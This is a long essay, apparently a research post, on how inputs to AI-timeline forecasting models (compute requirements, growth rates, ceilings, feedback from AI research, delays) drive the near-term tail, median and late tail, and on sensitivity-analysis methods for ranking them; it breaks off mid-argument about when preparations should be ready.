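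A deliberate halt works differently because it delays compute. Suppose governments freeze effective compute at the start of 2032, and growth later resumes at the old rate. In the invented model, a ten-year freeze moves the median ten years, to 2046.7, but leaves the late tail at 11.5% because compute still reaches its ceiling in 2056.7, before 2060. A freeze raises the late tail only if it lasts more than about 13 years. A twenty-year freeze raises it to 34% and moves the median to 2056.7.

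A ban on large training runs would probably do less than this. Chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep improving algorithms, so developers could recover much of the lost progress once the ban ended.

War is similar, unless it does lasting damage. If a war in 2035 destroyed nine-tenths of the world's AI chips and growth then continued at its old rate, compute would be 1 OOM behind its previous trend. The median would be 3.3 years later, but compute would reach its ceiling in 2050, so the late tail would stay the same. A war would change the late tail only if it disabled chipmaking for a long time or left the world economy too poor to pay for training.

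Ordinary regulation, such as safety testing or limits on power use, mostly slows growth. It would raise the probability of arrival after 2060 only if it stayed strict for decades in every country able to train a large model, since a single exception would be enough for AI to arrive earlier.

Causes like these may explain part of the gap that Hadshar found between the superforecasters' own probability of arrival by 2070 (3.75%) and the probability Cotra's model gives with their inputs (about 35%). They could explain all of it only if b were almost 90%. The superforecasters may also have expected a higher compute requirement than Cotra did, and we can't tell from their answers how much each explanation contributes.

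## Do models that include AI doing AI research show the same split?

In the invented model, as in Bio Anchors, AI does not affect how fast effective compute grows. But AI companies already use AI in their own research. If it speeds up algorithmic progress, effective compute grows faster and produces better AI systems, which speed up research further.

In a model with this feedback, growth after 2030 still can't affect arrival before 2030, but some inputs matter sooner. For example, if AI does most of the research by 2028, the speed of research after that affects the near-term tail.

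### Feedback in the invented model

Suppose AI starts to help with research once effective compute is within 2 OOM of the requirement, and that this doubles the growth rate of effective compute. If the requirement is 10³² FLOP, effective compute reaches 10³⁰ FLOP at the start of 2029 and covers the last 2 OOM in one year. Any requirement up to 10³² FLOP then allows arrival before 2030, which raises the near-term tail from 21% to 34%.

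At the median requirement of 10³³ FLOP, AI begins helping with AI research at the start of 2030. Compute then grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.3, and the median date moves from 2036.7 to 2033.3.

| Change | Before 2030, no feedback | Before 2030, feedback | Median, no feedback | Median, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 34% | 2036.7 | 2033.3 |
| Growth after 2030 halved | 21% | 34% | 2043.3 | 2036.7 |
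| Growth before 2030 lowered to 0.75 OOM a year | 11.5% | 21% | 2040 | 2036.7 |
| Help begins 3 OOM from the requirement | n/a | 42% | n/a | 2031.7 |

When the model includes feedback from AI doing AI research, halving growth after 2030 still doesn't change the early probability, and it delays the median by 3.3 years instead of 6.7. Slower growth before 2030 lowers the early probability by 13 points instead of 10, because it also delays the help from AI. The late tail stays at 11.5% with or without feedback, since AI help gets compute to its ceiling sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling.

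The last row shows the effect of changing an input that the simple model doesn't have. This change adds 8 points to the near-term tail and brings the median forward by more than a year and a half, so the input doesn't fit on either side of the split.

The formula P(arrival by t) = F(e(t)) also fails with feedback, because it assumes that compute follows the same path whatever the requirement. If the requirement is lower, AI begins to help earlier, so each requirement has its own path. A lower requirement therefore brings arrival closer both because less compute is needed and because compute growth speeds up earlier.

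### Davidson's Monte Carlo runs

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, separate from his earlier forecast based on base rates, starts from a compute requirement much as Bio Anchors does. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model then divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of them and automating all of them. Automated tasks and computing power for experiments determine the research effort. A growth equation with diminishing returns turns that effort into better software, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks.

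The model's threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to full automation of the economy and a more demanding threshold than transformative AI. Davidson's central setting has a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The table gives the date by which each share of the Monte Carlo runs has reached a milestone.

| Share of runs | AI automates 20% of research and development | AGI |
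|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2026.8 | 2029.1 |
| 20% | 2028.9 | 2032.2 |
| 50% | 2036.7 | 2043.2 |
| 80% | 2055.5 | 2070.6 |
| 90% | 2082.2 | after 2100 |

About 11% of the runs don't reach full automation of the economy by 2100. Interpolating between the rows gives about 13% for the near-term tail and roughly 30% for the late tail.

The middle column shows when feedback becomes strong enough to matter. In about three-quarters of the runs, AI does less than a fifth of research and development at the start of 2030. In those runs, the amount that automation speeds up research can hardly affect the odds of an early arrival, although it can move the median by years. Going from 20% to 100% automation of research and development takes a median of 4.3 years, with a 10th percentile of 1.6 years and a 90th percentile of 14.6 years.

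A more aggressive run of the model has a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. Its median date for full automation is 2033.7, compared with 2043.3 in the central run, and its probability of full automation before 2030 is about 28%, compared with roughly 11%. If the requirement explains the whole difference, lowering it by one order of magnitude adds about 3.4 percentage points to the probability before 2030, almost the same as Cotra's 3.5 points, and moves the median about two years earlier.

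### Why 28% and 2% went with similar requirements

In 2023 a researcher at Epoch AI published a forecast with a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. In the discussion that followed, he put his median estimate of the compute required at about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. A commenter asked what explained the gap between the 2%, which was the researcher's overall judgement, and the 28% from the aggressive run of Davidson's model.

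A small part of the gap comes from the requirement. The researcher counted one FLOP with 2023 algorithms as worth two with 2022 algorithms, which puts his median requirement about 1.3 OOM above the aggressive run's. At 3.4 percentage points per OOM, this lowers 28% to about 24%.

The researcher's main explanation was that Davidson's model leaves out regulation, deliberate delays and war. The commenter replied that there was at least a 20% chance of no significant delay of this kind by 2030, so delays couldn't account for a fourteenfold difference. A fifth of 24% is about 5%, and the researcher conceded that he should have said 3–6%. He blamed part of the error on the sliders of the forecasting tool he had drawn the curve with. He later raised the figure to 5% and then to 18%.

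The remaining disagreement was about the time between training a system and seeing its effects. His threshold for transformative AI included a year in which world output or energy use grew by 30%. He expected one to three years of deployment after training, fine-tuning and safety tests, and he added about four years for robotics. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough to train such a system, and that somebody might have completed a training run of that size by 2027, but he gave only a 2% chance of transformative effects before 2030.

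A fixed lag between training and effect changes the formula to

P(arrival by t) = F(e(t − lag))

In the invented model without feedback, a two-year lag cuts the near-term tail from 21% to 5.5% but moves the median by only two years, to 2038.7. A lag of this size is easy to overlook in a forecast centred on the 2040s, but for the years before 2030, a forecaster has to say whether "arrival" means the end of a training run or a change in the economy.

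### The length of task that counts as full automation

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where an Automated Coder would arrive. After that, it models AI's growing "research taste", its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.

One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of task length is than the one before. If the next doubling takes d OOM of effective compute and each later one takes g times as much as its predecessor, then n doublings take

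d × (1 − gⁿ) ÷ (1 − g)

When g is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, and the total is n × d. When g is below 1, the total approaches a limit, so a finite amount of effective compute is enough for tasks of any length. If g is 0.9, for example, three doublings take 2.7d instead of 3d, ten take 6.5d instead of 10d, and seventeen take 8.3d instead of 17d. Lowering g to 0.9 therefore makes little difference for someone who expects an Automated Coder after three more doublings, but it roughly halves the effective compute required for someone who thinks seventeen are necessary.

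Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that this parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect. When he set g to 1 and left his other settings unchanged, the date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster trend of recent models, whose horizons had doubled about every four months, the date was 2030. Since the parameter can move the median across 2030, it changes both the median and the odds of an early arrival.

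Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, adjusted its output by hand in December 2025 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. This made the median for an Automated Coder a year and a half later, moving it from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, moving it from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before his median. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened both ends of the distribution.

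The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he required at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

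Rough arithmetic reproduces most of his shift. April 2026 to late 2029 is about 44 months, or eight doublings at 5.5 months each. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, and the remaining 6.4 take about 26 months at the new pace, which gives mid-2028. About two-fifths of the change comes from his judgement of how long a task has to be, which no benchmark can settle.

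Partly for that reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, looked for other ways to set the requirement. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

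In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the required uplift would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months. Lowering the present uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound, more than doubles the wait and moves the date to spring 2030. Under this model, measuring AI's current contribution to coding more accurately would improve estimates of the odds of an early arrival more than defining the required uplift better.

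Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the full model was too confident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which removes one of the main reasons an Automated Coder might arrive late.

### Kwa's eight parameters

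Kwa found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand, and wrote a model with eight. It forecasts the date when AI can do more than 99% of the tasks in AI research and development, which he calls "clearly transformative AI". It has three relationships:

research output = (human labour ÷ share of tasks not automated)^α × compute^ζ

yearly growth rate of software efficiency = research output ÷ (software efficiency)^β

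share of tasks automated = an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute

People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when 90% of tasks are automated, each remaining task has ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much research benefits from more labour and more compute. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets more efficient. The parameter v sets the steepness of the S-curve. Kwa expresses it as 1/v, the "automation slowness", because going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v).

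Kwa drew the parameters from ranges and got a median date of 2032. He held growth in compute at 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then let it decline, much like the slowdown in the invented model. β and 1/v moved the median far more than the other inputs did.

Automation slowness, 1/v, has the same role in this model as the requirement distribution has in Bio Anchors. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, and he put automation at the start of 2026 between 25% and 50%. Starting from the midpoint, 37.5%, reaching 99% automation takes 3.3 OOM of effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, 6.3 OOM if it is 2.85, and 9.3 OOM if it is 4.2. At the model's initial pace of about 1.1 OOM a year, this would take 3, 6 and 8 years respectively. Automation slowness therefore affects the near-term tail as well as the median, since the low end of its range puts 99% automation before 2030.

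The difficulty exponent β works more like a change in a growth rate. Software improves fivefold a year at the start of every run, regardless of β, so the effect of β builds up over time. If we ignore the extra help from automation and set the other inputs to the middle of their ranges, software gains 0.8 OOM in the first year when β is 0.3 and 0.5 OOM when β is 1. After three years, the total gains are 2.8 and 1.3 OOM. The gap grows from 0.3 to 1.5 OOM, so β has much more influence on a date in 2032 than on one in 2027.

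The amount of labour, by contrast, matters little. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in the people available per task raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Compute grows quickly in the model whether or not AI automates anything.

Kwa's sensitivity chart shows the median year of 99% automation for each value of each parameter, but not the chance of arrival before 2030. An input with a "modest" effect on the median could still substantially affect that chance. For example, starting at 25% automation instead of 50% adds about 1.4 OOM to the distance, which takes a little over a year at the initial pace. A one-year delay hardly matters to a median in 2032, but in the invented model, delaying every arrival by one year cuts the near-term tail from 21% to 11.5%.

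Kwa also concluded that a date after 2036 would require both main inputs to be unfavourable. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above about 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. But this conclusion depends heavily on how he sampled the inputs. If each input's distribution peaks in the middle of its range, about 10% of runs have 1/v above 3.6 and about 4% have β above 0.9. He sampled the inputs independently, so only 0.4% of runs have both. If whatever makes automation slow also makes software harder to improve, the combination could be ten times as common.

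One of the AI Futures Model's developers objected that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than his model implied. His forecast also excludes a deliberate slowdown and a "wall", in which compute and labour growth slow around 2030 and companies find nothing new worth scaling up. Most of the late tail lies in those two cases, so we can learn little from his narrow range of dates about the probability of arrival after 2060.

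### Is AI already speeding up research?

In late 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

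When they kept only the runs that matched it, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. After the update, all the authors expected it in 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

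The 4% of runs that were kept are unusual, and the authors suspected that the model was also wrong. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implied that the speed-up grew more slowly than in most of the selected runs.

The METR estimate looks even more surprising under Kwa's equations. With α at about 0.2, AI would have to do about 92% of research tasks to raise research output 1.7-fold, and even with the highest α in his range it would have to do 78%. Kwa assumed 25–50% at the start of the year, and at the model's initial pace AI would be doing only about 55% by November. Either the METR estimate is too high, or labour matters more for research than he assumed, which would make the feedback stronger.

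Anthropic's recent speedup can also be explained without feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities had sped up in a similar way in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled and then stayed constant, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the frontier should by now be moving at four times its original speed, but each company sped up only once. On this reading, Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

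The choice between these explanations matters most for dates a few years away. Both imply that progress in 2027 will be faster than forecasters expected in 2024, but only feedback implies that it will keep accelerating.

### Pretraining gains and algorithmic progress

Similar doubts apply to a sharp change in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

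*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, argues that most of the jump was OpenAI catching up, because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the model it finished around March 2026 drew on two years of accumulated research. gw suggests that OpenAI then used a backlog of compute to scale up in several steps over the next five or six months, and offers this account as a baseline hypothesis against which to judge other explanations. If it is right, a forecaster should count the jump as a single gain in effective compute. An extra half an OOM by 2030 adds about 6 points to the invented model's near-term tail and brings the median forward by 1.7 years. Extrapolating the steeper line would give far larger changes.

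In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason not to read too much into one curve. He noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

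If training runs were smaller than outsiders believed, a forecaster who infers effective compute from what models can do would mainly raise the share due to algorithms rather than change the total. The near-term tail then depends more on algorithmic progress, which AI could accelerate. The median depends on whether algorithms keep improving when hardware growth slows. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the assumption of Whitfill and colleagues that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does.

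### Delays inside and outside the loop

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the modelling slightly understated the effect. Research continues during the postponement, so the company will have better algorithms to use when training begins.

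Requiring a company to wait before using each new model for its own research would directly slow the feedback from AI doing AI research. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60–90 day wait would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They attribute these modest delays to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

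In the invented model without feedback, delaying every arrival by 126 days lowers the probability of arrival before 2030 by about 4 percentage points, while a delay of two to three days lowers it by less than 0.1 points. Both measures take effect well before 2030, so a modeller could not predict this difference from timing alone.

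## How can a modeller test which input drives which output?

The date when a change takes effect gives a good first guess about which outputs it can move. Feedback and delays can make that guess wrong, so a modeller has to check it by running the model. The modeller should first choose the outputs, which for a timeline model are the near-term tail, the median date and the late tail. The modeller then gives each uncertain input a plausible range and ranks the inputs separately for each output.

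The models described so far don't come with such rankings. Kwa's sensitivity chart for METR covers only the median. Epoch AI ran the simulations for Davidson's model, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the accompanying analysis of parameter importance "superficial".

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input and holds the others at their central values, as in the earlier table for the invented model. The results are easy to read because any change in the output must come from the input that moved. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, give this as one reason modellers keep using the method. Another reason they give is that models tend to crash when many inputs move at once.

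One objection to changing inputs one at a time is that it explores only a small part of the possible combinations when there are many inputs. Suppose each input's range is one side of a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs, but only about 0.25% with ten.

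The corners matter when inputs reinforce one another, as the superforecasters' low starting cost and slow growth did. In the earlier table, slower growth before 2030 delays the median date by 3.3 years, and slower growth after 2030 delays it by 6.7. Both changes together delay it by 13.3 years, more than the 10-year sum of the separate delays.

### Sorting the runs into two groups

Regional sensitivity analysis, also called Monte Carlo filtering, varies all the inputs at once. Hornberger and Spear describe an early use of it in *An Approach to the Analysis of Behavior and Sensitivity in Environmental Systems*. They wanted to know why an alga was overrunning Peel Inlet in Western Australia, but had too little data to fit a model. So they gave each of 19 parameters a plausible range, ran the model 626 times with random values, and checked only whether each run produced a bloom like the real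 one. Of the 626 runs, 281 produced such a bloom and 345 did not.

They then compared the values of each parameter in the two groups. Seven of the 19 parameters had similar values in both groups, including those for nutrients arriving from the river and groundwater. This suggested that light, rather than nutrients, was limiting the alga's growth.

A forecaster can replace "bloom" with "arrival before 2030". For a Monte Carlo version of the invented model, let each run draw four inputs independently:

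- the requirement, from the same distribution as before (a median of 10³³ FLOP and a standard deviation of 2.5 OOM)
- growth before 2030, from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.2
- growth after 2030, anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45 OOM a year with equal probability
- the ceiling, anywhere from 10³⁴ to 10³⁸ FLOP, with equal probability for each OOM

Of the 10,000 runs, about 2,230 (22%) have an arrival date before 2030 and go into the early group, and the other 7,770 or so go into the second group. The median arrival date is 2036.7, and 14.5% of runs have an arrival date after 2060 or no arrival at all.

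Modellers usually measure the difference between two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap, at any value of an input, between the shares of the two groups' runs that fall below that value. It is 0 if the groups look identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The table gives the distances that a very large number of runs would produce.

| Input | Arrival before 2030, against the rest | Arrival after 2060 or never, against the rest |
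|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Growth before 2030 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Growth after 2030 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0.31 |

A run arrives before 2030 if the base-10 logarithm of its requirement is at most 27 + 4 × its annual growth before 2030, so only these two inputs can separate the early runs from the rest. The requirement separates them far more because it varies by 2.5 OOM, while the uncertainty in growth accumulates to only 0.8 OOM by 2030. On average, the early runs have a requirement of about 10²⁹·⁸ FLOP and growth of 1.08 OOM a year, compared with 10³³·⁹ FLOP and 0.98 OOM a year for the rest.

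In the late group, the ceiling replaces early growth as the main driver. The group contains 14.5% of all runs. Nearly all of these (13.9% of all runs) have a requirement above their ceiling, so compute never reaches the requirement, however fast it grows. Growth after 2030 matters only in the few runs where compute is still growing in 2060.

With 10,000 runs, chance alone can easily produce distances of 0.03 or 0.04, so a modeller could miss the effect of later growth on the late tail. The problem is worse for rarer events, because a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 leaves only 200 early runs to compare.

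Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, point out this difficulty and also that the method handles interactions poorly. For example, an input that brings arrival forward in half of the runs and delays it in the other half can have the same distribution in both groups.

### Sharing out the variance

Sobol indices measure how much of an output's variance would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the true value of one input. The output can be a yes-or-no question. If p is the overall probability of arrival before 2030, then

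first-order index of an input = variance of P(arrival before 2030 | input) ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

In the Monte Carlo version of the invented model, the index is about 70% for the requirement, 5% for growth before 2030 and zero for the other two inputs. The remaining 25% comes from the interaction between the requirement and early growth, because faster growth changes the outcome only in runs where the requirement is nearly within reach. A total-order index adds an input's interactions to its own share, which gives 30% for early growth. A modeller who looked only at the 5% would wrongly conclude that measuring current growth was hardly worth the effort.

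Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used this approach to study whether AI research could keep accelerating without more hardware or more researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 random draws. Learning the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run would remove 45% of the variance, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from the interaction between that rate and the other inputs. Acceleration was sustained in none of the fifth of draws where the rate was slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

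Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The ranking of the inputs depends on the same ranges. Efficiency progress ranks first in large part because estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

### Indices for a median or another quantile

Sobol indices describe influence around the mean, and the inputs that matter there may not matter in the tails. Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, proposed choosing the index to fit the quantity of interest. Their method gives a new index for a quantile, and for the probability of crossing a threshold it gives the Sobol index of an output that records only whether the threshold was crossed.

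Their example adds two independent random numbers, one always positive and the other always negative, with mirror-image distributions. Both have a Sobol index of 50%, but at the 10th percentile of the sum, their formula gives 0.64 for the negative number and 0.12 for the positive one. At the 90th percentile, the values are reversed. Similarly, early growth and the ceiling each matter more at one end of a timeline distribution.

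Quantile indices are hard to estimate, and Raguet and Marrel also find them harder to interpret than an input's effect on a probability. For a median arrival date, a simpler method is usually enough. The modeller sorts the runs by one input, divides them into ten equal groups and finds the median date in each. The other inputs still vary within every group, and the result is in years.

Other methods compare the whole output distribution before and after fixing an input. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) recommends these "moment-independent" methods for skewed or many-peaked outputs, though it finds their results less intuitive. They are a poor fit for timelines because they summarise the change in a single number, which can't show whether the input moved the early or late end of the distribution.

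### Runs without a date

About 14% of the runs in the invented model never arrive, so they have no date to include in a mean or variance. Modellers often give these runs a cut-off date, such as 2100. Moving the cut-off to 2200 makes the mean 14 years later, although the forecast itself has not changed. Even with the cut-off at 2100, about nine-tenths of the variance in dates comes from whether a run arrives at all. A Sobol analysis of those dates would therefore mostly rank inputs by their effect on the late tail, even if the modeller meant to study the median.

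Surveys have the same problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which experts could choose any year up to 5000, or "never", for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. In one group, the median year for 90% confidence was 2080, but the mean was 2247 and the standard deviation was 515 years. A few very late answers can pull the mean this far from the median, and no early answer can offset them.

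The median avoids the problem if runs without arrival count as later than every date. Probabilities before 2030 and after 2060 avoid it too.

### Correlated inputs

The Monte Carlo version draws its inputs independently, but if the requirement is low, AI systems will probably impress investors sooner and attract more spending. A correlation of −0.5 between the requirement and growth before 2030 raises the probability in the near-term tail from 22% to 25%. The median date doesn't move, because the correlation widens the spread of the gap between requirement and compute in both directions.

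Correlation can also make an irrelevant input look important. Suppose growth after 2030 has a correlation of −0.5 with the requirement, while early growth stays independent. Runs that arrive before 2030 then tend to have fast growth after 2030, and the distance between the groups for that input rises from 0 to 0.34. That is more than the 0.21 for early growth, even though growth after 2030 can't affect whether a run arrives before then.

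Shapley effects can divide an output's variance among correlated inputs. They average the extra variance each input explains over every order in which the modeller could learn the inputs, so the shares always add up to 100%. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2021) applies them to the probability of crossing a threshold. Here they would still assign later growth a share, because knowing it helps predict early arrival. To find out whether later growth causes early arrival, the modeller has to check the equations, or change that input alone and rerun the model.

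### Ranges, units and structure

An input with a fixed value always gets an index of zero. In the Monte Carlo version the slowdown always starts in 2030, so its date doesn't appear in any ranking, even though starting it in 2028 would cut the near-term tail from 22% to 9%.

An input with a narrow range has the same problem to a lesser degree. If the standard deviation of early growth were 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.2, its first-order index for arrival before 2030 would rise from 5% to 17%. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust input ranges until the output looks acceptable, so the reasons for each range deserve as much scrutiny as the ranking of inputs.

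A modeller can easily overlook the spread of the requirement distribution, because it stays the same in every run while the sampled requirement varies. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) measures how changing an input distribution would alter a threshold probability, without any new runs. A forecaster can do this by giving more weight to runs whose requirement is more likely under the new distribution than under the old one. The method works better for narrowing a distribution than for widening it, because few of the original runs lie far out in the tails.

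Rankings also depend on the unit. Fast early growth (the 90th percentile of its range) raises the near-term tail by about 12 points from its 22% baseline, while slow early growth (the 10th percentile) lowers it by 11. Fast growth has a slightly larger effect in points, but slow growth has a larger effect as a ratio, because it halves the probability while fast growth multiplies it by 1.6. Log-odds can give yet another order, as they did for the superforecasters' inputs.

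None of these tests can reveal an error in the structure of the model. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a theoretical paper on AI systems that improve themselves, gives an example. Its smooth version reaches runaway growth after 16.65 months, so there is no chance of it within a year. If the same progress comes from a few large ideas that arrive at random, the chance within a year is 14–20%, although this figure depends on how the two versions are matched. Making small changes to the inputs of the smooth version would not reveal that assuming smooth progress lowers the early odds.

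Hornberger and Spear took the same view of their own model, which assumed that phosphorus was the limiting nutrient. They wouldn't have used it for any decision about the inlet without a thorough study of a nitrogen version.

### What to report

The most useful summary is a table with one row for each input and one column for each output. In each row below, one input moves from a low value to a high one while the others keep varying at random. The first two rows shift the requirement distribution by an order of magnitude in each direction, and the other three use the 10th and 90th percentiles of the input's range as the low and high values.

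| Input | Before 2030 | Median date | After 2060 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median requirement, 10³² to 10³⁴ FLOP | 35% to 13% | 2033 to 2040 | 8% to 24% |
| Spread of the requirement, 1.5 to 3.5 OOM | 12% to 29% | no change | 6% to 21% |
| Growth before 2030, 0.74 to 1.26 OOM a year | 11% to 35% | 2040 to 2033 | 15% to 14% |
| Growth after 2030, 0.18 to 0.42 OOM a year | no change | 2041 to 2035 | 16% to 14% |
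| Ceiling, 2.5 × 10³⁴ to 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP | no change | no change | 29% to 5% |

Each column has a different order, and a chart of median dates alone would leave out the ceiling and the spread of the requirement.

Alongside the table, the modeller should state the threshold for arrival, the source of each range, any correlations, the share of runs that never reach the threshold, and which inputs stayed fixed. Total-order indices for the two probabilities are worth adding if the model runs quickly, because they include interactions that the table's rows leave out.

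A modeller needs a separate table for each model structure, unless they assign each structure a probability and draw it at random like any other input. In the version of the invented model without random growth or ceilings, adding feedback from AI research raised the near-term tail probability from 21% to 34%. Moving early growth from the middle of its range to the 90th percentile has about the same effect. No row of the table above would show the effect of adding feedback.

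## Which number from the distribution should a decision use?

In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that no single year can guide a plan, though people who ask for an AI forecast usually want one. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system would probably bring about transformative AI, although the definition doesn't mention effects on the world.

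Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI early. His distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. His 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

### Why a single year misleads

Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away. If he reported only the median, he would say "four years", which Ord thinks almost everyone would hear as "three to five years".

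The most likely date is no better, because it depends on how the forecaster divides the calendar. The most likely single year in Kokotajlo's distribution is 2028, which falls in the current American presidential term, but the most likely term is the next one. The distribution gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term is more likely partly because it lasts four full years, while the current one had less than three left in March 2026. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be planning for about a third of the distribution.

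Ord worries that when a named year passes without incident, critics will dismiss forecasters and anyone associated with them. Many news outlets reported *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a firm prediction, although he and his co-authors meant it as an illustration.

Ord's own forecast is for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, which leaves about a 30% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2038.

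On this distribution, AI could transform the world within a few years, but it is more likely to do so in 10 to 20 years. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines is between people making these two claims. Someone worried about catastrophe talks about the next few years because so much is at stake if AI comes early, while someone more cautious talks about the 2030s and 2040s because AI is more likely to arrive then.

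### When should preparations be ready?

Suppose a government wants to have an emergency plan in place when transformative AI arrives. Each year after arrival without the plan causes a loss of *a*. Each year of keeping the plan ready before arrival costs *b*, which covers staff, equipment and whatever else the money could have paid for.

Now consider delaying the readiness date, r, by one year. If AI has already arrived by then, the delay costs *a*. If it hasn't, the delay saves *b*. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as

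b × (1 − P(arrival by r)) > a × P(arrival by r)

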